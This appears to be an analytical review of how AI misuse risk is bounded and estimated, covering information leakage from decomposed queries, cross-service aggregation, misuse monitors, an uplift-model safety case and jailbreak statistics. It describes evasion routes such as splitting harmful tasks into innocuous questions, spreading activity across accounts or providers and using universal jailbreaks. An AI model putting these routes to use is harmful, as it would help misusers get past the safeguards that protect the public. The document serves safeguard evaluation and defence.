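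Suppose somebody has hidden a key under one of eight pots in a row, each a different colour, and you know neither the order of the pots nor which one hides the key. You learn from one reply that the key is under the red pot, and from another that the red pot is third from the left. Either reply alone leaves all eight positions equally likely, so it leaks 0 bits about the key's position. Together they reveal the exact position, which is 3 bits. All 3 bits are in the dependence term, and a service that checked each reply separately would allow both.

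The theorem also fails for the measure that Glukhov and colleagues use, even when the dependence term is zero. Suppose a harmful question has three possible answers. The user thinks the impermissible one is 10 per cent likely and each of the two harmless ones is 45 per cent likely. The user asks whether the first harmless answer is correct, then asks the same about the second. Each reply on its own leaks 0.086 bits on average, so the theorem would limit the pair to 0.17 bits. The pair actually leaks 0.33 bits on average, because two "no" replies make the user certain of the impermissible answer. The error is in the last step of the proof, which sums over all answers although the measure includes only impermissible ones. The theorem is correct for ordinary mutual information.

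A sound limit comes from the chain rule of information theory. If S is the answer to the harmful question and Y₁ to Yₖ are the service's replies, then

I(S; Y₁, …, Yₖ) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(S; Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁).

Each term is the information that one reply adds for a user who already has all the earlier ones. If no term exceeds ε, the total cannot exceed kε. Glukhov and colleagues prove the same bound for their measure. The bound also holds for an adaptive user, as long as ε covers the reply to every question the user might ask next. In the pots example, the first reply adds nothing and the second adds 3 bits, so a service that limited each reply to less than 3 bits would withhold the second.

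If ε is 0.01 bits, a reply that leaks this much about a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers raises the user's chance of guessing correctly only from 50 to about 56 per cent. But 1,000 such replies may leak 10 bits in total, enough to pick out one possibility from 1,024. They may leak less, since a reply that repeats an earlier one adds nothing.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use the same sum to calculate how many queries an attacker needs. Their main formula divides log₂(1/δ) by the leakage per query, where δ is the accepted chance of error. This cannot be right for every yes-or-no question. One fully informative reply is worth 1 bit and settles the question, but the formula requires at least seven replies for a 1 per cent chance of error. Their version for K equally likely possibilities is sound:

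number of queries ≥ [(1 − δ) log₂K − 1] / leakage per query.

If each query leaks 0.01 bits, an attacker needs at least 800 queries to identify one of 1,024 possibilities with at most a 10 per cent chance of error. Halving the leakage doubles this minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin assume that the randomness in each reply is independent of earlier replies, which excludes cases like the pots.

### Bits and harm

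One objection to measuring harm in bits is that the same number of bits can do very different amounts of harm. Ten bits could be the whole combination of a three-digit safe or ten trivial details. The measure of Glukhov and colleagues partly answers this objection because it ignores permissible knowledge. But somebody still has to decide which knowledge is impermissible, and the measure treats all impermissible knowledge as equally dangerous.

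The value of a bit also depends on what the user already has. Suppose the safe locks permanently after one wrong attempt. The first two digits provide 6.6 bits and raise the chance of opening it from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The third digit provides only 3.3 bits but raises the chance from one in ten to certainty.

A limit in bits can still restrict harm if experts can show how much knowledge the harm requires. Suppose a project needs one fact out of about a trillion equally likely possibilities, which is 40 bits, and the user starts with no information about which is correct. Rearranging the formula for K possibilities shows that an average leakage of 10 bits limits the chance of identifying the fact to 27.5 per cent. This is a weak result because an average of 10 bits could mean that one user in four learns all 40 bits and the others learn nothing.

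The objection is therefore largely right. The chain rule can bound how much information a user gets, but turning that bound into a value for h2 takes expert judgement about what the user could do with the information.

Brown and colleagues measure how many hard tasks a misuser can complete, rather than measuring in bits. They compare the result with that of a weak model that anyone can download and that does not refuse. Their test used 50 biology questions that safeguarded models usually refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 scored 1.3 per cent when asked directly. A weak model alone did little better than guessing, but it scored 50.6 per cent when it combined GPT-5's answers to harmless-looking questions.

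Counting completed tasks measures harm more directly than counting bits of information, but a correct answer to a multiple-choice question is still far from a completed attack. Brown and colleagues also chose questions that weak models had failed, which makes the gain look larger than it would be for a typical question.

### Several accounts and several services

The chain rule works in the same way if a user has several accounts or uses several services. If H₁ is everything the user learned from the first service, H₂ everything from the second, and so on, the total is

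I(S; H₁) + I(S; H₂ | H₁) + I(S; H₃ | H₁, H₂) + …

If each of ten providers could guarantee that its service adds at most 1 bit to what the user learned from the services earlier in this sum, the total would be at most 10 bits. But the second provider does not know H₁, so at best it can calculate I(S; H₂), the leakage from its own service alone. If the user learns from one service that the key is under the red pot and from another where the red pot is, both providers will calculate a leakage of zero.

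Permitted answers from real models can add up to harmful help. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that two models used together completed 43 per cent of a set of harmful programming tasks, while neither completed more than about 3 per cent alone.

A provider could get a valid sum by assuming that each user may already know anything else. It would then have to keep everyone from learning where the red pot is, in case someone knew that the key was under it. For a language model, the same assumption would rule out sharing any ordinary fact that could complete a dangerous plan.

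### What a provider can observe

A provider can read the requests and answers on its own service and can usually see payment details and network addresses, but it cannot see what a user asked another service, ran on a private computer or read in a library. It may not know that two of its accounts belong to the same person.

A provider can look for misuse across all of an account's conversations together. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses a language model to check the service's output in each session against a list of capabilities that experts have written for each type of attack. It combines the capabilities found across a user's sessions and flags the user once they include a set share of what some attack requires. In 336 test scenarios, this method caught 75 per cent of the misuse, compared with 44.6 per cent when a model judged each session alone.

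The method missed a quarter of the cases, and it can detect only attacks that experts have broken down into parts. Its false alarms would also be a problem in a real service. The reported scores imply that about 95 per cent of its flags were correct. If half of the scenarios were misuse, it wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of the harmless ones. At these rates, in a service with a million users, 100 of them misusers, it would flag about 75 misusers and 36,000 innocent people.

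Brown and colleagues also found that detection improved when a classifier saw a user's most suspicious requests together. They measured the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. That chance rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users with the larger of two classifiers, and from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one. Misusers who also sent many harmless requests were still hard to identify without many false alarms.

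Detection also has to come in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using simulated conversations with AI agents. In some of these, a user divided a harmful task into acceptable parts. The monitors they propose distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones well, scoring 0.95 on the same kind of scale. But for divided tasks, none of the 17 was good at raising its first alarm after the first harmful step and before the task was complete. If the alarm comes after the user has received the last answer they needed, banning them can prevent only later harm.

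Pramod and colleagues call the full set of harmful aims "unknowable in advance", which makes any list of forbidden aims incomplete. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering harmful prompts and outputs faces significant computational barriers.

### Shared monitoring

Both user-level methods depend on linking a misuser's requests to one identity. Isak and Dressman assume that misusers do not spread their activity over several accounts, and suggest that later work could link accounts by payment method, device or network address. Linking accounts across companies would require providers to share data.

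If providers share only the names of banned users, sharing doesn't help until one of them has recognised the misuse. Suppose an attack needs ten capabilities, a user has obtained a different five from each of two services, and each provider flags users at six. Neither provider will flag the user, so neither will have a name to share. If they combined their records of which capabilities the user had obtained, they would see all ten.

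With combined records, each provider could use the chain rule to estimate what its next answer adds to the answers the others have already given. This would considerably reduce privacy, because companies would be pooling records on millions of people who had done nothing wrong. A misuser with a separate identity at each service could still avoid detection, as could someone who got part of the help from a model on a private computer, which sends no records to anyone.

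### Help from open-weight models

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove such a model's safeguards. The developer cannot ban these users or see their requests.

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag varies by skill and test. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The true lag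 may be longer, since *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two.

A developer can limit either the total help available to users of its service or the help that the service adds to what they could get elsewhere. Uplift, the increase in expected harm compared with a world in which the service is not deployed, depends on the added help. Suppose that misusers can complete 30 per cent of the steps in a harmful project with open-weight models and 50 per cent if they also use the service. The service adds 20 percentage points. If a new open-weight model lets them complete 50 per cent on its own and the service adds nothing to that, the service's contribution falls to zero, even though its safeguards are the same and misusers can complete as many steps as before.

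Outside help can also increase what a service adds. If the user has already learned from an open-weight model that the key is under the red pot, the service's harmless reply about the order of the pots adds 3 bits instead of none. A developer therefore has to compare what misusers achieve with the open-weight model alone and with the open-weight model and the service together, rather than test its service alone and subtract what an open-weight model can do. It has to repeat the comparison when a stronger open-weight model appears. At the current average lag, a comparison with the best open-weight model could be out of date within months.

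Comparisons with other companies' services can hide harm in another way. If five services all give the same harmful help, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own service would change nothing. Each company's bound on added help could therefore be zero, even if withdrawing all five services would eliminate the harm.

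## From residual assistance to expected harm

The harm from residual assistance depends on how many people try, how long they persist, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, published in May 2025, combines these quantities in one calculation, applied to a novice making a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

The AI Security Institute helped write the safety case. According to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim is to let a developer set thresholds on measured safeguard performance, so that it can decide from test results whether to release a model.

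### The claims in the safety case

The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk from a class of pathways by more than a threshold. Clymer and colleagues support it with three narrower claims: that only one pathway in the class could raise the risk above the threshold, that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that pathway below it, and that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards for as long as the service runs.

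Most of the evidence concerns how well the safeguards work. The tests give a cautious estimate only if the test requests resemble those of a real misuser, the testers are more capable than the average novice, and the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Expert assessment is the only evidence listed for the choice of requests. Clymer and colleagues doubt that an assistant could fake good behaviour in tests, partly because language models at the time did not seem able to do so consistently. A developer would have to recheck this judgement for each new model.

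### Safeguards measured in lost time

In the sum for residual harm, the barriers either work or fail on each demand. Clymer and colleagues instead assume, in effect, that a persistent person eventually gets each answer, and measure how long that takes.

The developer first prepares a set of requests that a misuser would need answered, and hides it from the team that builds the safeguards. Testers then try to obtain the answers, while the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled and how long it took. The developer plots time against the number of requests fulfilled to get a curve, E(r), which is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

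Several rules favour the testers. They can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real project would require a particular order. They see a score after each submission, although they can submit only once every five minutes. The developer pays contractors a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company.

One of the test's rules is less clearly conservative. The developer usually waits 24 hours to repair newly found weaknesses, but repairs them after three fulfilled requests if that comes sooner, because a tester with a working method could otherwise get through all the requests in a day. More frequent repairs make the testers' job harder. Clymer and colleagues still count the rule as conservative because, they argue, a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If the experts who supply that figure are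 wrong, the test overstates the time a misuser would need.

A separate test measures how much time account bans add. Experts then adjust the result for illegal ways around bans, which paid testers cannot try. Suppose a misuser needs half a day per request to get past the refusals and classifiers. Suppose also that they lose an account after every ten requests and need five days to replace it. Bans then add another half day per request, so E(r) is r days. If the misuser can get other people's accounts immediately, E(r) is r/2 days.

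### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to convert lost time into expected harm. The model has seven inputs, and the last column of the table gives illustrative values for a worked case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | attempts a year | experts | 5 |
| T | time spent on an attempt | experts | 48 days on average |
| D | damage per success | experts | same for every success |
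| p_none(t) | chance of success after t days without the assistant | experts | t/24,000 |
| p_pre(t) | the same with an unsafeguarded assistant | experts, using tests of its abilities | t/2,400 |
| Q | requests a day with an unsafeguarded assistant | experts, using the same tests | 2 |
| E(r) | time to get past the safeguards for r requests | red team | r days |

The expected damage a year is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. If f(t) is the probability density of the time people spend, then

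R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

Here R_none is the risk without the assistant, R_post is the risk with the safeguarded assistant, and U is the uplift. The red team's curve enters through a fourth equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, a misuser makes r requests in r/Q days. With them, the same misuser needs E(r) more days to get equally far, and then has the same chance of success.

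In the published paper, equation 2, for R_none, contains p_pre where the definitions call for p_none. This must be a misprint. Taken literally, the equation would subtract the risk of the unsafeguarded assistant, and the uplift would be negative for any safeguard that slowed misusers down.

In the worked case, 16 days of work with an unsafeguarded assistant involve 32 requests. Getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 32 days, so the safeguards triple the time needed, and p_post(t) is t/7,200. All three success curves are straight lines, so only the average length of an attempt matters. The expected number of successes a year is

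5 × 48/24,000 = 0.01 without the assistant,

5 × 48/2,400 = 0.1 with the assistant and no safeguards, and

5 × 48/7,200 = 0.033 with the safeguards.

The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.09 to 0.023, a reduction of 74 per cent, but the risk is still more than three times what it would be without the assistant. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, and readers would probably form very different impressions of the service. The choice of figure doesn't affect the safety case, which compares the uplift itself with the threshold.

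Safeguards that multiplied the time by ten would remove all the uplift, because misusers would then work no faster with the assistant than without it. If safeguards multiplied the time by 20, the equations would give 0.005 successes a year, half the number expected without the assistant. But that result assumes that misusers would keep using a service that slows them down. A cautious developer should therefore never set p_post below p_none when estimating harm.

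The average delay can also make the safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose they do not slow half of the misusers, perhaps because those misusers have found a method that always works, and slow the other half by a factor of five. The average factor is still three, but the expected number of successes is 0.06 rather than 0.033. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, and the developer needs its whole distribution, especially the results for the fastest testers.

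### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They concede that some are false, but they think a developer can make all of them conservative. Without that adjustment, most can lead the developer to underestimate the uplift.

The model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, so it ignores shorter attempts. If the straight line for the safeguarded assistant also held for those attempts, 100 people who each tried for two days would add 100 × 2/7,200, or 0.028, successes a year, nearly doubling the total. The assumption is reasonable only for projects that take weeks.

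It also assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. An assistant that makes a project look feasible could attract people who would not otherwise have started. If it doubled the attempts to ten, the expected number of successes with safeguards would be 0.067 and the uplift 0.057, well over twice the original figure. But the prospect of being reported to the police may put some people off.

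Links between attempts do not affect the expected number of successes as long as each attempt's chance of success stays the same. But links can change that chance. A misuser who passes on a working method makes later attempts more likely to succeed, an effect the model leaves out. Later attempts would be less likely to succeed if an epidemic alarmed governments into tightening controls.

The fourth assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. But an assistant might also steer its user towards a more damaging course of action. Doubling the damage per success would raise the uplift as much as doubling the number of attempts.

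The model also assumes that misusers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but spend longer on them. A sensible misuser would skip any request that takes more time than it saves. If one request in eight provides nearly all the help, 16 days of work require only four days of getting past the safeguards instead of 32. The safeguards then multiply the time by 1.25 instead of three, and the expected number of successes is 0.08. A misuser who can assemble the help from permitted answers may lose even less time. The red-team test covers only part of this adaptation, because testers still have to fulfil each request.

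The last assumption is that a misuser makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues advise setting this number at an upper bound to keep the case conservative. This works for the red-team test, because testers can then use a working method more often before the developer repairs the weakness. In the fourth equation, however, an upper bound makes the case less conservative. If Q is really two requests a day and experts set it at three, each day of work appears to involve more requests, and so more delay. With E(r) and p_pre unchanged, the safeguards seem to multiply the time by four, and the expected number of successes falls from 0.033 to 0.025.

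A developer can offset such errors by setting other inputs high, such as entering ten attempts a year when experts expect five. But the developer would need to know roughly how large the errors are, which the red team cannot tell them.

### The claim that only one pathway matters

All of this concerns a single pathway. The evidence that no other pathway could take the risk over the threshold comes from experts' assessment of tests of the assistant's dangerous abilities, and the experts might overlook a pathway.

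The claim also leaves a gap when the experts are right. Suppose the threshold is 0.04 added successes a year. The main pathway contributes 0.023, and three lesser pathways contribute 0.007 each, with the same damage per success. The main pathway alone is below the threshold, and so are the three lesser pathways combined, at 0.021. But all four together add 0.044, which is above it. The top claim, which covers the whole class, is then false although the claims beneath it are true as worded. A developer could close the gap by reserving part of the threshold for the lesser pathways and showing that they fit within it.

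For a class with many routes to harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a representative task that is particularly easy or particularly close to legitimate work. If testers cannot get the assistant to help with that task, they probably cannot get help with the others. That inference needs separate evidence, because a classifier may recognise one kind of request much better than another.

### The one-month response

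Safeguards that pass a test may fail months later, so the hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing while the service runs, giving testers months to look for weaknesses and the means to find or buy any method that a misuser could. If it predicts from a test that the risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month, restricting access if nothing else works.

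Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which somebody releases a method that defeats the safeguards completely. The risk then rises gradually, because people partway through an attempt still have work to do. With the example settings, it crosses the threshold three months after the release, which would leave the developer time to act.

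The delay depends heavily on those settings. In the worked case, suppose every attempt lasts exactly 48 days and the safeguards fail completely today. An attempt that ends in 12 days will have had 36 days with safeguards and 12 without, so its chance of success is

36/7,200 + 12/2,400 = 0.01.

At five attempts a year, that is a rate of 0.05 successes a year. Subtracting the 0.01 expected without the assistant leaves 0.04, so the uplift reaches the threshold after 12 days, not three months. After 30 days, the uplift is 0.065. A developer with these numbers would have to promise a response much faster than one month. The delay would be three months only if attempts lasted longer or the risk started further below the threshold.

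The simulation also assumes that the new method does not change how many people try or when they start, although news of a working method could easily bring in more people. It further assumes that a misuser's progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using. Someone who had saved up unanswered questions might advance much faster than the simulation predicts once the safeguards were gone.

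The month begins when the developer identifies the problem, which may be some time after misusers do. People who already have their answers keep them after the developer restricts access. Continuous testing shortens the delay before discovery, but the safety case does not quantify that delay.

### Harms that need few answers or little time

Clymer and colleagues consider this kind of safety case hard to justify when a small number of requests can lead to serious harm. In the worked case, a misuser whose project needed two answers would face a two-day delay, which would deter hardly anyone. If the harm also took only a few days, the developer would have no time to respond, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. The method suits projects that need weeks of work and many answers. The worked case has 32 requests in each attempt, which favours the method.

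They also warn that a developer that makes every input pessimistic may keep raising false alarms. But making the inputs less pessimistic weakens the case for treating the result as a bound. Only one of the seven inputs, E(r), comes directly from the red team.

The AI Security Institute mentions two alternatives. A developer might argue that the model is not capable enough to cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards, or society might make itself harder to damage, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. Such protection can lower D or the chances of success in the uplift model. Halving D in the worked case would halve the expected damage from every attempt, including those made without the assistant.

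### A laboratory trial and the success curve

The success curves p_none and p_pre strongly affect the result, but there is little direct evidence about either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how a virus is made. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the comparison is close to that between p_pre and p_none.

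The trial's main outcome was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks within 39 four-hour sessions. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with language models causing either a large reduction in success or a substantial increase.

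With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in an unplanned Bayesian analysis. They estimate that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded about six days sooner at one task, growing human cells. This earlier success gives some support for measuring the assistant's effect in time, although the time to complete the core tasks did not differ significantly.

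In the worked case, the assistant without safeguards made success ten times as likely. If the true factor were 1.42, the uplift without safeguards would be 0.004 successes a year. If it were 2.62, the uplift would be 0.016, still less than the 0.023 that remained with safeguards in the original calculation, so the choice of success curve can affect the estimate more than the safeguards do.

But the effect on a whole project could exceed the upper end of the interval. The trial's organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. If a project had five independent stages and an assistant raised the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.42, the chance of completing all five would rise by a factor of 5.8. The trial also tested novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues note that later tools and more skilful users could produce better results,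 and advise against treating their estimate as a worst case.

Computer-based tests would give a steeper curve. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised their average accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. Experts who estimate p_pre from such tests have to judge how much of this gain would carry over to the laboratory, and the trial suggests that much of it might not.

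### Forecasts of biological risk

Another way to estimate the final risk is to ask people for it directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent for 2028. That estimate would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

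Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This does not mean that the risk is now 1.5 per cent, because people in the laboratory trial who had access to the same model completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. A high score on the test was evidently weaker evidence that a model would help novices than the experts had supposed.

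The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if governments also required the most advanced models to stay closed, developers protected those models against attempts to get round their safeguards, and companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about 90 per cent of the increase in risk. The published medians do not separate the effect of the AI safeguards from that of the screening, so a developer cannot attribute the whole reduction to its safeguards.

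In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later compared forecasts of the laboratory trial with its results. The median of 77 forecasters expected 12 per cent of people to complete the core tasks without language models and 27 per cent with them. Virologists were the least accurate, expecting 30 and 40 per cent. In a safety case, overestimating the assistant's help errs on the safe side. But a developer can't count on experts to overestimate, since most participants in the 2025 survey expected the written test result years later than it came.

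After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. In the original survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200, so a developer could find a respectable expert to support almost any threshold.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a future trial found that language models raised novices' success rate from 5 to 25 per cent. Their median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so it only about doubled, whereas the uplift model would give a fivefold increase for its one pathway. The forecasts are compatible with the model if about a third of the baseline risk, 0.1 percentage points, depends on novices' skill and the rest does not, since 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. The definition of a human-caused outbreak included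 laboratory accidents, which novices' skill would hardly affect. If 50 per cent of novices succeeded, the same calculation gives a risk of 1.2 per cent, and the forecasters gave 1.3.

### Quantitative models of misuse

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) also divides the risk into steps, but into different steps from those of Clymer and colleagues. Its model covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model's six quantities are the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die.

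Righetti supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning an attack. In his estimates, this help also doubles the share of science graduates who would try. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and the expected number of deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because the newcomers are less likely to try than trained biologists.

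His 90 per cent range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. A developer who wanted a bound rather than an estimate would have to start near the upper end, at more than ten times the central figure. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five generalist forecasters, gave similar values, with a median rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

These results resemble those of the Forecasting Research Institute, but the sources are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring. The institute helped run Righetti's survey, and Righetti was also a researcher on the laboratory trial.

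*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of computer crime, each for a different kind of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimated how they would change as AI scored better on two tests of hacking skill. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes such test scores as indirect evidence for risk. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack. Language models simulating experts supplied them for the others, and one human expert checked those for implausible values.

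In seven of the nine models, current AI increased the expected damage. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none accounted for most of it. The uplift model allows only the chance of success to change, so it would understate the increase. For example, if AI raised each factor by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴), but the uplift model would show an increase of only 50%. The result also suggests that, for computer crime, the claim that only one pathway is important would be hard to defend.

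Murray and colleagues found that the human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and less about the chance of success. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of uplift than the humans did, and gave their answers with more confidence. A developer who used only simulated experts would have got a lower and more confident estimate of risk simply because of that choice.

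They publish their numbers so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact values for now. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case would have to base its decision on an exact value, because it releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.

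## What developers and institutes have claimed

Anthropic has published long arguments about the misuse of its Claude models, but decided that it could not put an exact value on the risk. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of a catastrophe in which AI helped somebody obtain a weapon.

The report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its top claim is that the safeguards meet Anthropic's own standard, which requires them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interprets this as a duty to identify the most likely ways AI could help somebody make and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. The report therefore concludes that the safeguards are sufficient, but this conclusion doesn't state a frequency or level of risk. A safeguard could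 be a significant obstacle and still leave more harm than a regulator would accept.

Anthropic counts only the harm that capable AI adds beyond what attackers could cause with the kinds of tools available in 2023. This is stricter than comparing a service with its current competitors, because the baseline does not rise when other companies release stronger models.

### Attacks on the classifiers

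Anthropic expects a malicious user without expert training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them (1.2 per cent) obtained answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 2.7 per cent. But people can copy a jailbreak, so the share who succeed matters less than how long a working method stays available.

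Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Successful answers averaged 4.8 points for detail across the eight questions, while answers from a model without safeguards averaged 7.0. But participants had little reason to aim higher, since they could move on once they reached the passing score, and on one question their answers scored better than the unrestricted ones (4.8 against 4.4). A developer could not safely use these scores to lower its estimate of h1, the chance of harm after the barriers fail.

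Before release, Anthropic tested newer classifiers on 10,000 examples, made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions. The classifiers missed 0.3 per cent of these, and 1.7 per cent of a set of attacks that had drawn detailed answers in earlier outside testing. An attack counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the request or the answer, so both rates already account for any tendency of the input and output checks to fail together. Anthropic does not report a combined miss rate for the classifiers and its slower safeguards, such as monitoring after the event. It also warns that the classifiers in its public service are smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to defeat.

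### The one published frequency

In the report's one numerical forecast, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. This describes how often people could bypass the safeguards, and estimating how often harm would result requires a further assumption about how misusers work.

The misuser in the previous section's worked case makes 32 requests at two a day. If a jailbreak were available only one day in ten, those 16 days of requests would take 160 days, and the person might well give up. But a misuser who saved up all 32 questions would need only one day with a jailbreak, and would wait about ten days for it on average if such days came at random. Anthropic considers the first kind of misuser far more likely, but says it cannot be confident about how much people could gain from a short session.

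Anthropic lists six other routes a misuser might take: finding a private jailbreak, buying one, exploiting an exemption given to a trusted customer, stealing the model, using a copy that someone else stole and released, or asking only questions that look harmless. It judges each route unlikely but gives no numbers, so readers cannot calculate the combined probability. If "unlikely" meant a 5 per cent chance in a year for each route, and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed in that year would be 26 per cent.

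Anthropic's argument about harmless-looking questions is that it designed the classifiers to block this tactic. That aim is weak evidence that they do, because Brown and colleagues got useful help from another company's safeguarded model by asking such questions.

The argument does not cover some routes to harm. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the measures do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions, or requests for single facts that are commonly available. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also changed a footnote in its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from its standard for protecting the model against theft. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Publishing such exclusions is better than leaving them unstated, because a reviewer can try to limit how much harm each could allow. Anthropic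 does not attempt this, although it acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough to enable harm.

### From "sufficient" to "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, gave a level of risk instead of repeating the earlier claim that safeguards were sufficient. The company called its contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" for known types of chemical and biological weapon, and "low", with substantial uncertainty, for new types. By then it also had nine months of experience to compare with its expectations.

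| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public universal jailbreaks | available one day in five to ten, or less | none known since May 2025 |
| Repairs | quick ones often possible in 1 to 10 days | jailbreaks found privately took longer than hoped |
| Monitoring after the event | a possible way to find jailbreaks in use | a lower priority, because it led to too little action |
| Highest payment for a reported jailbreak | $26,000 | $45,000 |
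| Exemptions from the classifiers | given to whole organisations | given to individuals within large organisations |

Nine months without a public jailbreak is limited evidence for the 2025 forecast, and it is weaker if repairs are slow. If Anthropic would have noticed every jailbreak, the 3/n rule gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/0.75, or four a year. If each took ten days to repair, jailbreaks would be available for up to 40 days a year under that bound, or one day in nine, which barely supports the forecast. If each took 30 days, the bound would be one day in three, which is too high to support it.

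Anthropic found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the weakness behind one may also stop others that nobody has reported. Anthropic presents this overlap as reassuring in its main discussion of dependence. Until a weakness is fixed, however, the overlap gives misusers several ways to exploit it.

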